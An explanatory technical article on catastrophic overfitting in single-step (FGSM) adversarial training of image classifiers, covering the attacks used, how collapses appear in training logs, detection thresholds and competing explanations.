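# Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training: how it appears and how it is detected

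## Single-step adversarial training and the attacks used to test it

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The trainer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. The attacks take up most of the computation. Single-step adversarial training reduces this by computing only one gradient per image for the attack, and its best versions come close to the results of methods that need much more computation. But it sometimes fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which a run that has gone well for twenty epochs (passes through the training images) loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks during the next one, while the usual training logs look normal.

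### The objective and the budget

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an image x whose true label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

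Here δ is the change to the image, with one number for each pixel value. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to classify the changed images better. A small value of the whole expression would guarantee a small loss for every allowed change, not only for the changes somebody tried. Finding the worst change exactly is computationally intractable for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it, and the guarantee is only as good as the approximation.

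"Allowed" means within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change permitted to any single pixel value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, independently of the others. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes used in most of the work described here. Each image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours).

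### Three attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image (training uses the gradient with respect to the weights), keeps only the sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

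In a toy example, an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 50 and 200, and a classifier computes the score 4p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ − 450 and answers "cat" when the score is positive. The score is 400 − 100 + 200 − 450 = 50, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score. With the standard logistic loss, and with pixel values and score divided by 255, the gradient is about (−1.80, +0.90, −0.45). FGSM uses only the signs, so it lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. At a budget of 8/255 the pixels become 92, 58 and 192, and the score becomes 368 − 116 + 192 − 450 = −6, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

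The score fell by 8 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 56. That sum has one term per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real images are so easy to attack because they have thousands of pixels, and invisible changes that each lower the score slightly add up to a large drop.

FGSM is exact for this classifier, since no other change within the budget lowers the score further. This is not guaranteed for a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. If the gradient changes direction as the image is altered, one long step in the initial direction can produce an image that does not fool the network.

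Random-start FGSM first jumps to a random point η inside the budget, computes the gradient there, takes a step of size α, and clips the result, meaning that it cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε:

δ = Clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)) )

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, got their best results with a step size of α = 10/255 at a budget of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated that the average perturbation at this setting is about as long as that of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Suppose the random start in the toy case is (+3, −5, −6). A step of ten levels gives (−7, +5, −16), which clips to (−7, +5, −8). The score falls from 50 to 4, and the classifier still outputs "cat". On a linear model, the random start can only weaken the attack. Any benefit from the random start comes from its effect on training.

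Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several small FGSM-like steps, recomputes the gradient before each one, and clips back into the budget after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models against PGD with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface. It usually starts at a random point, and a tester can run it again from other random points. Each extra run is called a restart. To see how much one run might miss, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, and no starting point led to a far higher loss. This is good evidence that a single run misses little on the ordinary and PGD-trained networks they examined, but it may not hold for every network.

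All these attacks depend on the model's gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term gradient masking for a model that lacks useful gradients for building adversarial examples. A gradient-based attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist, so its failure is not evidence of robustness. Training can cause gradient masking unintentionally.

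### Reading a reported accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which attack was used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 87.3% on clean images and, under attacks with the same perturbation budget, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

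PGD-10 has ten steps. PGD-50-10 has fifty steps and ten restarts, and an image counts as robust only if all ten runs fail to fool the model. Wong and colleagues used this attack, with steps of 2/255, for their final CIFAR-10 evaluations. It is thorough but slow, requiring up to 500 gradient computations per image, or five million for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, unless the tester skips images on which the attack has already succeeded. The fastest training run in the same paper needed about 1.5 million, so a full test can take three times as much computation as the training it checks. This partly explains why people prefer to check with something faster.

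It also matters which images are used to measure accuracy. The model learns from the training images. The trainer holds back validation images and uses them to make decisions during training, especially which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to keep. Test images are used only for the final measurement. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compare more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions. They set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. A set of 1,000 images is easily large enough to detect a forty-point drop in accuracy, but too small to rank two methods that differ by half a point.

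### What the single step saves

The compute used in training can be measured in forward-backward passes, each of which runs a batch of images through the network and then works back to a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch, to update the weights. FGSM training needs two, one to compute the attack and one to update the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, count roughly K + 1 passes for training against PGD with K steps, so PGD-10 training needs about eleven. Per epoch, FGSM training should therefore take about twice as much compute as ordinary training, and PGD-10 training about five and a half times as much as FGSM training.

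Wong and colleagues measured 25 seconds per epoch for random-start FGSM and 105 for seven-step PGD on the same graphics card, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from counting gradient computations. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM took 15 epochs and a little over six minutes, while PGD took 10 epochs and seventeen and a half minutes.

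Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 figures show the state of the field in 2026. The last column gives results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. LIET is a recent single-step method that removes label information during training. "Averaged weights" means a running average of the model's weights during training.

| Training method | Training time (seconds) | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
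|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| Random-start FGSM | 1,902 | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 7,027 | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% |

Under AutoAttack, LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD result in well under half the time. Under PGD-50 LIET scores higher, so the ranking depends on the attack. Pan and Yao keep each run's best checkpoint, and Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that plain FGSM runs under the same protocol collapse around epoch 20 of 100. The 37.3% for plain FGSM therefore almost certainly comes from a model saved before the collapse. The random-start row's AutoAttack accuracy averages three runs that vary widely, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.15 for LIET.

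### How the single step fell out of favour and came back

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM training together with the attack. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM loss. Its error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on examples made with FGSM, the same attack used in training.

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, using a one-step attack that pushes each image toward the class the model rates least likely. At a budget of 8/255, the trained model's accuracy was 74.5% under the one-step attack, close to its accuracy on clean images. Under the multi-step version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a model with no adversarial training, so the training gave almost no protection against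 the stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that models trained on FGSM could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, which should be impossible if the attack works as intended.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why single-step training can fail to produce robustness. A model can reach a low loss on single-step examples either by becoming robust or by changing so that the single step finds only weak perturbations, and training rewards both equally. Mądry and colleagues reported in the same year that FGSM training at large budgets gave no robustness against PGD, while PGD training did. PGD training became the standard, partly because it remained effective under later testing. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, they found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking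 and broke six of those completely, but PGD training held up.

PGD adversarial training was also slow. Shafahi and colleagues put the original CIFAR-10 training at about four days on one graphics card. Their "free" method uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it matched seven-step PGD training in 785 minutes instead of 5,418. Wong and colleagues noticed that the free method starts each perturbation where the previous one ended, and guessed that it worked because of this nonzero start. They returned to FGSM to test the idea. FGSM training with a zero start produced a model with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. A random start gave 44.0% robust accuracy, and a step size of 10/255 raised this to 46.1%, about the level of the original PGD model.

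A step of 16/255 brought robust accuracy back to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues found that models in such runs had been reasonably robust and then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it may also have caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail. The random start only partly solves the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed within months that it works up to a budget of 9/255 on CIFAR-10 but leaves 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. New remedies were still appearing in 2026. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes one, describes models whose FGSM accuracy climbs above their clean accuracy as PGD accuracy drops to nearly zero.

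Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of accuracy against multi-step attacks during training, often within a single epoch, while accuracy against the attack used for training stays high or rises. Its speed distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

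## What the collapse looks like in the training record

Most training logs have one line per epoch, so catastrophic overfitting appears in them as a sudden change from one line to the next. More detailed records show that the change happens gradually over a short period, and that some images lose their protection well before others.

### Epoch by epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack produced changes almost as harmful as those from the multi-step attack. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, widening the gap from 3.4 to 86.7 points.

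In a log that includes FGSM accuracy, the collapse appears as a sudden improvement in that metric. Somebody who watches only the training loss, FGSM accuracy and clean accuracy would think the run was going well and have no reason to stop it.

Other groups have recorded the same sudden collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained with FGSM for 200 epochs and saw it around epoch 13. FGSM accuracy rose on both training and test images as PGD-10 accuracy fell. In Pan's run, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, used random-start FGSM at 16/255, double the usual budget, and saw the collapse in epoch 13. The epoch of collapse varies a good deal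 across runs, but the sudden drop looks much the same. All of these runs used CIFAR-10 and 18-layer networks of one family, so their agreement is weaker evidence about other data and other networks.

### Inside the epoch

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) recorded a collapse batch by batch. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using random-start FGSM, with the budget of 8/255 and step size of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommended. After the first 240 batches of epoch 71, accuracy under seven-step PGD began to fall rapidly and FGSM accuracy began to rise.

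Both accuracies were measured on the training batches, and by then the network had seen each image about seventy times. A model that has overfitted in the ordinary sense does well on images it has trained on and worse on new ones. Here the network lost its robustness on its own training images, so the failure is in generalizing from one attack to another and has little to do with new images.

Pan saved the weights of an FGSM run every 100 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a second run, with checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall took 75 batches. Pan trains on 49,000 images in batches of 128, so an epoch has 383 batches and the steep part lasts about a fifth of an epoch. Evaluating once per epoch will therefore usually give measurements from before and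 after the fall, but none during it.

The batch-level record comes from a new run, separate from the original. Pan also found that adding batch-level measurements changes the sequence of random numbers, and so changes which runs collapse. The figure of seventy-five batches therefore comes from very few runs, and the collapse may take more or fewer batches in other set-ups.

A model using the running average of the weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout the collapse. In the 200 to 300 batches before it began, the direction of the training attack had already started to diverge from that of PGD.

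### Which images go first

A fall this steep could mean that every image loses its protection at once. To check this, Pan ran PGD-10 on the same 1,000 validation images at each checkpoint around the collapse. The attack started from the same random points every time, so only a change in the weights could change the result. Pan counted an image as lost at the first of three consecutive checkpoints where the attack succeeded.

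The images lost robustness in stages. Of those that were robust at the beginning, 16% lost it at least 100 batches before the median image did. Robust accuracy was a little over 40%, so these early losses amounted to roughly 70 images, or seven points of accuracy. A decline of that size is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation when it is spread over several checkpoints.

The images lost early in the collapse tended to be those the healthy model had classified least securely. Pan measured this by the margin, the network's score for the correct class on the unmodified image minus its highest score for any other class. The median margin was 1.02 for the images lost early and 1.62 for the others. A second, independently trained run lost its images in a somewhat similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between the two runs (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The order therefore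 depends partly on the images and partly on the run.

Pan separately tracked groups of images with different margins to test whether the low-margin images could give an early alarm. The alarm went off no earlier than one based on the average over all images.

### Recovery and relapse

The run in which Kim and colleagues recorded a collapse at epoch 71 had already collapsed once before. Accuracy under seven-step PGD dropped sharply at epoch 22 and stayed low for more than twenty epochs. The model was robust again from epoch 45, then collapsed at epoch 71 or 72 and did not recover in the remaining 128 or so epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was scheduled to drop at epochs 60, 120 and 160, so neither the collapses nor the recovery coincided with a drop.

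This model would have tested as broken at epoch 30, sound at epoch 60, and broken again at epoch 200. One good result late in a run therefore doesn't show that the final weights are sound.

Researchers disagree about how often models recover from a collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli say that a collapsed model hardly recovers by itself, but they also report that Li and colleagues (2020) attribute the success of random-start FGSM to its ability to recover from collapses. The run of Kim and colleagues partly supports both views, since the model recovered once and then failed for good.

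Models can also collapse again after outside intervention. Zhao and colleagues restored collapsed models with one epoch of training on clean images, but the collapse tended to return. One of Pan's runs collapsed five times in 31 epochs, even though the training procedure was resetting the weights to their running average.

### Higher accuracy under attack than without it

Kim and colleagues tested their collapsed CIFAR-10 models at the end of training. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 84.5% on unmodified test images, 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.1% under PGD-50-10. Although FGSM is designed to cause errors, the models made about two thirds fewer errors on FGSM images than on unmodified ones.

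The extra correct answers came from images that the model got wrong without an attack. When Kim and colleagues counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, FGSM accuracy was 84.4%. FGSM had turned almost none of the correct answers into wrong ones. The other 10.7 points came from images that the model classified correctly only after the attack, or about 1,070 images in a test set of 10,000.

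Some evaluation scripts save time by attacking only the images that the model already classifies correctly and counting the rest as failures. These scripts can never report an FGSM accuracy above the clean accuracy, so the reversal doesn't appear in their logs.

Kurakin and colleagues had noticed this reversal on ImageNet four years before the collapse was named. Their model, trained and tested with FGSM, scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at 8/255. The FGSM score was also higher than the clean score at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255. They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and a single step turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern. A network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it.

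They also gave a test for whether a single image's label has leaked, which is that the model correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. In their experiments the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. A model trained and tested with a single step toward the class it rated least likely scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also vanished when the attack took several steps, presumably because the changes to the image are more varied and harder to recognise.

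Kurakin and colleagues then re-examined the handwritten-digit classifier from the original FGSM paper and found label leaking there too, though on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. The attack still caused far more errors than label leaking removed, which explains why nobody had noticed it.

Access to the true label probably does not fully explain the reversal. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even with attacks that had no such access, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. In its measurements, a small step in the attack's direction could lower the loss, so the attack was helping the classifier whether or not it used the true label.

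It is impossible to tell whether the ImageNet model had collapsed in the later sense, because Kurakin and colleagues published results for trained models without an epoch-by-epoch record under a multi-step attack. At the end of training, a model that was never robust looks much like one that was robust and lost it.

The reversal also does not appear in every collapsed model. The table compares four collapsed models trained with random-start FGSM. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has somewhat larger photographs and 200 classes.

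| Collapsed model | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 26.2% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

In the third row, FGSM accuracy is four points below clean accuracy, as in an ordinary model, yet the network has no robustness left. With a slightly different network on CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues got nearly equal accuracies of 50.3% and 50.0%. FGSM accuracy well above clean accuracy is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with a model, but a model without this reversal may still have collapsed.

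### What happens to clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stays high during the collapse and often rises. In a run reported by Zhao and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 54.7% at the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy to 80.8% in the final model, while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 26.0% to 0.0%.

The collapse accounts for only part of that 26-point rise, because the two models are many epochs apart and clean accuracy normally improves during training. Pan's seven-point rise within 100 batches is a better estimate of the collapse's effect, because clean accuracy normally improves little over so few batches.

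On harder data, however, collapsed models had lower clean accuracy than models that did not collapse. The collapsed Tiny ImageNet model of Kim and colleagues classified only 26.2% of clean images correctly, against 46.3% for a model trained with two-step PGD, which did not collapse. The gap was smaller for the CIFAR-100 model in the table, which had a clean accuracy of 39.4%, against 48.7% when Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty that prevented the collapse.

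That CIFAR-100 model also scored 52.4% on images with only the random starting noise added, thirteen points more than on the images without noise. Random-start FGSM trains the network only on altered images, so nothing in the training objective directly protects accuracy on the originals. A trainer who expects a collapsed model to have high clean accuracy could see 26%, conclude that the learning rate or the data is at fault, and never run PGD.

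### Definitions, and a rule for logs

Wong and colleagues defined catastrophic overfitting as a failure in which robust accuracy under PGD "suddenly and drastically drops to 0% (on the training data)". They gave no threshold for "suddenly", and many later authors measure robust accuracy on test or validation images rather than training data.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the attack used for training, together with a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack used for evaluation. Both changes occur on training and test images. They describe this as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training images.

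This wording doesn't depend on FGSM because the same collapse occurs in training with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest change needed to alter the classifier's answer. After an FGSM collapse, small steps in the attack's direction are more effective than the full step. After a DeepFool collapse, large steps are still more effective than small ones, but the steps that the attack produces have become too small to work. In both cases, the training attack no longer works, while a stronger one does.

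The two-attack definition of catastrophic overfitting is better than Pan and Yao's description, in which a model's robustness abruptly falls to near zero "even as its clean accuracy remains high". Their description fits CIFAR-10, but it may not cover the Tiny ImageNet model, whose clean accuracy was 26.2%. The two-attack definition does cover that model, which had 49.0% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

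Counting collapses in training logs requires numerical thresholds. Pan's rule, which uses validation accuracy measured once per epoch, counts a collapse when PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The 30-point threshold excludes gradual declines, and the three-epoch requirement excludes brief dips. The FGSM condition excludes runs in which the network has stopped classifying anything properly, since a network that guesses among ten classes also scores about 10% under PGD.

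Here is an invented log from a CIFAR-10 run:

| Epoch | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71% | 46% | 42% |
| 18 | 72% | 47% | 43% |
| 19 | 70% | 45% | 37% |
| 20 | 78% | 74% | 3% |
| 21 | 80% | 83% | 1% |
| 22 | 81% | 86% | 0% |
| 23 | 82% | 88% | 2% |

PGD-10 accuracy drops by 6 points between epochs 18 and 19, which is too little to count under the rule, and by 34 points between epochs 19 and 20. In epochs 21 to 23 it stays at 2% or below, while FGSM accuracy stays at 74% or above. The rule therefore dates the collapse to epoch 20, but confirming this requires the results through epoch 23. The rule is designed for reading finished logs, and using it as an alarm during training would waste three epochs. FGSM accuracy first exceeds clean accuracy in epoch 21, one epoch after the drop.

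Suppose instead that the epoch 20 evaluation had come midway through the collapse, with PGD-10 accuracy at 19%, and that accuracy had reached 3% in epoch 21. The drops would be 18 and 16 points, so the rule would not detect a collapse, although accuracy had fallen just as far. If a collapse takes 75 batches and an epoch has 383, an end-of-epoch evaluation will fall during the collapse in about one case out of five. Some of those cases will still include a drop of more than 30 points, but a person reading the log should also add up the drops in accuracy over two consecutive epochs.

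The thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but need to be changed for other settings. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Zhao and colleagues' best checkpoints from unmodified random-start FGSM had a PGD-10 accuracy of 26.0% with one network and 28.2% with another, so a 30-point drop was impossible. The same is true of FGSM training on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where Pan and Yao report a PGD-10 accuracy of 21.4% for the best checkpoints. In such settings, the drop has to be measured as a share of the accuracy reached so far.

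The 10% ceiling can also fail, because an attack with only ten steps can make a collapsed model look slightly robust. Zhao and colleagues also trained with FGSM-MEP, a variant that starts each attack from a running average of the perturbations found in earlier epochs. One collapsed model still had 11.4% accuracy under PGD-10, just over the ceiling, but 3.7% under PGD-50 and 0.1% under AutoAttack.

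Changing the rule's numbers would not help with one of Pan's own runs, where validation PGD-10 accuracy was still 59.2% at the end of training. On test images, accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution. If so, no rule based on validation accuracy could have found the collapse.

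## Why accuracy on the training attack rises as robustness disappears

During a collapse, FGSM stops finding the changes that fool the network, although such changes still exist within the budget. Researchers broadly agree that the immediate cause is a loss that is no longer nearly linear around each image. They disagree about why training makes the loss less linear, and about what the network does with the attacked images once the attack stops working.

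### How a full step can miss

FGSM in effect uses the gradient at the original image to estimate the loss across the whole perturbation budget. This estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes within that budget.

Take an invented image and follow the FGSM direction away from it. Let t be the fraction of the full step, so that t = 1 uses the whole budget, and let m(t) be the margin of the correct class over the runner-up. The network is correct as long as the margin is positive. Suppose that

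m(t) = 1 − 6t + 6t²

At t = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −6, so the linear forecast is 1 − 6t.

| Fraction of the step | Change per pixel at 8/255 | Linear forecast | Actual margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 levels | +1 | +1 | correct |
| 0.25 | 2 levels | −0.5 | −0.125 | wrong |
| 0.5 | 4 levels | −2 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 0.75 | 6 levels | −3.5 | −0.125 | wrong |
| 1 | 8 levels | −5 | +1 | correct |

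The forecast margin for the full step is −5, but the actual margin falls below zero partway and returns to +1, its starting value. The network misclassifies the image for every t between about 0.21 and 0.79. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches t = 0.25 on its first step and fools the network. An FGSM test checks only t = 1, so it counts the image as robust.

FGSM training also computes the loss only at t = 1, where it is already low, so nothing in the objective penalises the dip. As the loss comes to follow this pattern on more images, accuracy on the training attack rises and accuracy under PGD falls.

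### The same dip in trained networks

Kim and colleagues found such dips in real networks and called the phenomenon decision boundary distortion. An image counts as distorted if the network classifies it correctly both unperturbed and after the full FGSM step, but misclassifies it after some fraction of that step. They checked 100 points along the step for each image. In their run where robustness collapsed, recovered and collapsed again, distortion appeared with each collapse and disappeared with the recovery. Networks trained with two-step PGD showed no distortion in 200 epochs.

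Distortion could be only a symptom of the loss of robustness, even though the two appear at the same time, so the group also changed the training to test this. Their method computes the single-step direction, tries a few evenly spaced points along it, and trains on the misclassified point closest to the original input. With three such points, accuracy under PGD-50 was 33.9% after 200 epochs, compared with 0.1% for random-start FGSM.

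This method often stops short of the full step, so it might succeed simply because its perturbations are smaller. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM, matching the method's average perturbation size in each epoch but using one size for every image. That run still collapsed, so the method seems to work because it fits the step to each image. This supports the view that training fails when it never checks points partway along the step, but it does not explain why the dips form.

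An attack that takes several long steps can miss adversarial examples for the same reason a single-step attack does. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) trained with PGD at a budget of 16/255 and found that taking more steps did not prevent catastrophic overfitting when each step was 12/255 or longer.

### Too little variety in the perturbations

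Wong and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, also offered the earliest explanation. FGSM without a random start changes nearly every pixel by exactly −ε or +ε. The network never trains on anything in between, so it might learn to resist only those two values. In support, they found that PGD changed most pixels by close to ±ε on a healthy model, but changed more of them by smaller amounts on a collapsed one. The hypothesis also explained why a random start helped and why a very long step, which pushes pixels back to ±ε, undid the benefit.

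Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 examples after moving every pixel change to −ε or +ε, so that each example lay at a corner of the budget, as in FGSM. Over five runs at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 averaged 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM. Training can therefore be stable without pixel changes between −ε and +ε, provided the attack finds a harmful corner.

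Another proposed explanation is that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. If so, a shorter step with no randomness should work as well. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% of random-start FGSM, while plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%. All three figures come from checkpoints saved before any collapse.

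Perturbation length doesn't fully explain the collapse either. The control by Kim and colleagues used shorter perturbations and still collapsed. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) cites a later method, N-FGSM, that prevents the collapse with larger perturbations. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and does not clip the resulting perturbation.

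A random start may only delay the collapse of robustness. Jia and colleagues found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) that it moved the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Li and colleagues tested their view that a random start mainly helps a run recover by training with plain FGSM and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The model kept its robustness through several collapses and recoveries, while a run with a random start and no PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

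### A single filter

To find which weights make the loss nonlinear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters, at a perturbation budget of 10/255. It collapsed in the same way as a deep network, so catastrophic overfitting requires neither depth nor a huge number of weights.

After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours and so amplifies fine noise. The filter feeds units that output zero when their input is negative. On an ordinary image, most of these units were off, but a little random noise switched on nearly half of them. Each switch changes the gradient, so the gradient at the image poorly predicts the gradient nearby.

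Removing the filter largely restored the linearity of the loss. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and at a random nearby point, rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. A value near 1 means the loss is nearly linear. The finding may not extend to deep networks, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for filters responsible for the collapse and could not identify any.

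### Easy features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the training images. They reasoned that observing collapses would not be enough, and tried to produce one where it does not normally occur. To each CIFAR-10 image x with label y they added a faint pattern v(y), the same for every image of a class:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Each pattern changes a pixel by +1 or −1 before scaling, so β is the pattern's strength in the same units as the budget. The pattern predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn.

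At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 did not collapse. With the patterns added, the result depended on β:

- When β was far below ε, the network ignored the patterns and trained as usual.
- When β was far above ε, the attack could not hide the patterns, and the network became robust by using them alone.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

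In the third case, the pattern is enough to classify an unattacked image but not an attacked one, so a robust network must combine it with harder features of the photograph. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which features a network was using by testing it on images without patterns and on images carrying the pattern of a different class. Before the collapse, the FGSM-trained network used both the photograph and the pattern, as a PGD-trained network did. After the collapse, its accuracy fell on both test sets, so it was relying on the pattern alone, like a network with no adversarial training.

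They infer from this that the network makes its loss more curved to combine easy and hard features, and that the curvature eventually stops FGSM from finding harmful changes. Training then no longer pushes the network to be robust, so it goes back to the easy features. The loss of networks trained with PGD also became more curved at first, but the curvature then levelled off, since PGD can still find harmful changes on a moderately curved loss.

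A second version of the data gives the strongest support for this sequence. The group removed from each photograph everything that overlapped with the added patterns, so the two kinds of feature no longer interacted. A simple classifier could then be robust using the patterns alone, and the network did not need to combine features. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the strengths and budgets tested.

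The basic experiment was repeated on other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and on a larger network. Nobody has identified the corresponding features in natural photographs, and the one attempt to remove them had mixed results. At 8/255, filtering the fine detail out of CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same images. At 16/255, FGSM training on the filtered images still gave 0.0% robust accuracy, so fine detail may contribute to natural collapses but cannot be the only feature involved.

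### Reading the label from the attack

In some collapsed models, such as the CIFAR-10 models of Kim and colleagues, accuracy on FGSM images rises well above clean accuracy. The perturbation must therefore be helping the network classify the images, because a harmless perturbation would only bring accuracy up to the clean level.

He et al. tested this by giving each image a random label, running FGSM as if that label were correct, and checking whether the network then predicted it. FGSM is meant to push the network away from the label it uses, so an ordinary network should predict the random label on fewer than 10% of CIFAR-10 images. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 did so on up to about 40%, and one trained at 16/255 on more than 90%. At 16/255, the prediction depended mainly on the perturbation and hardly at all on the original image.

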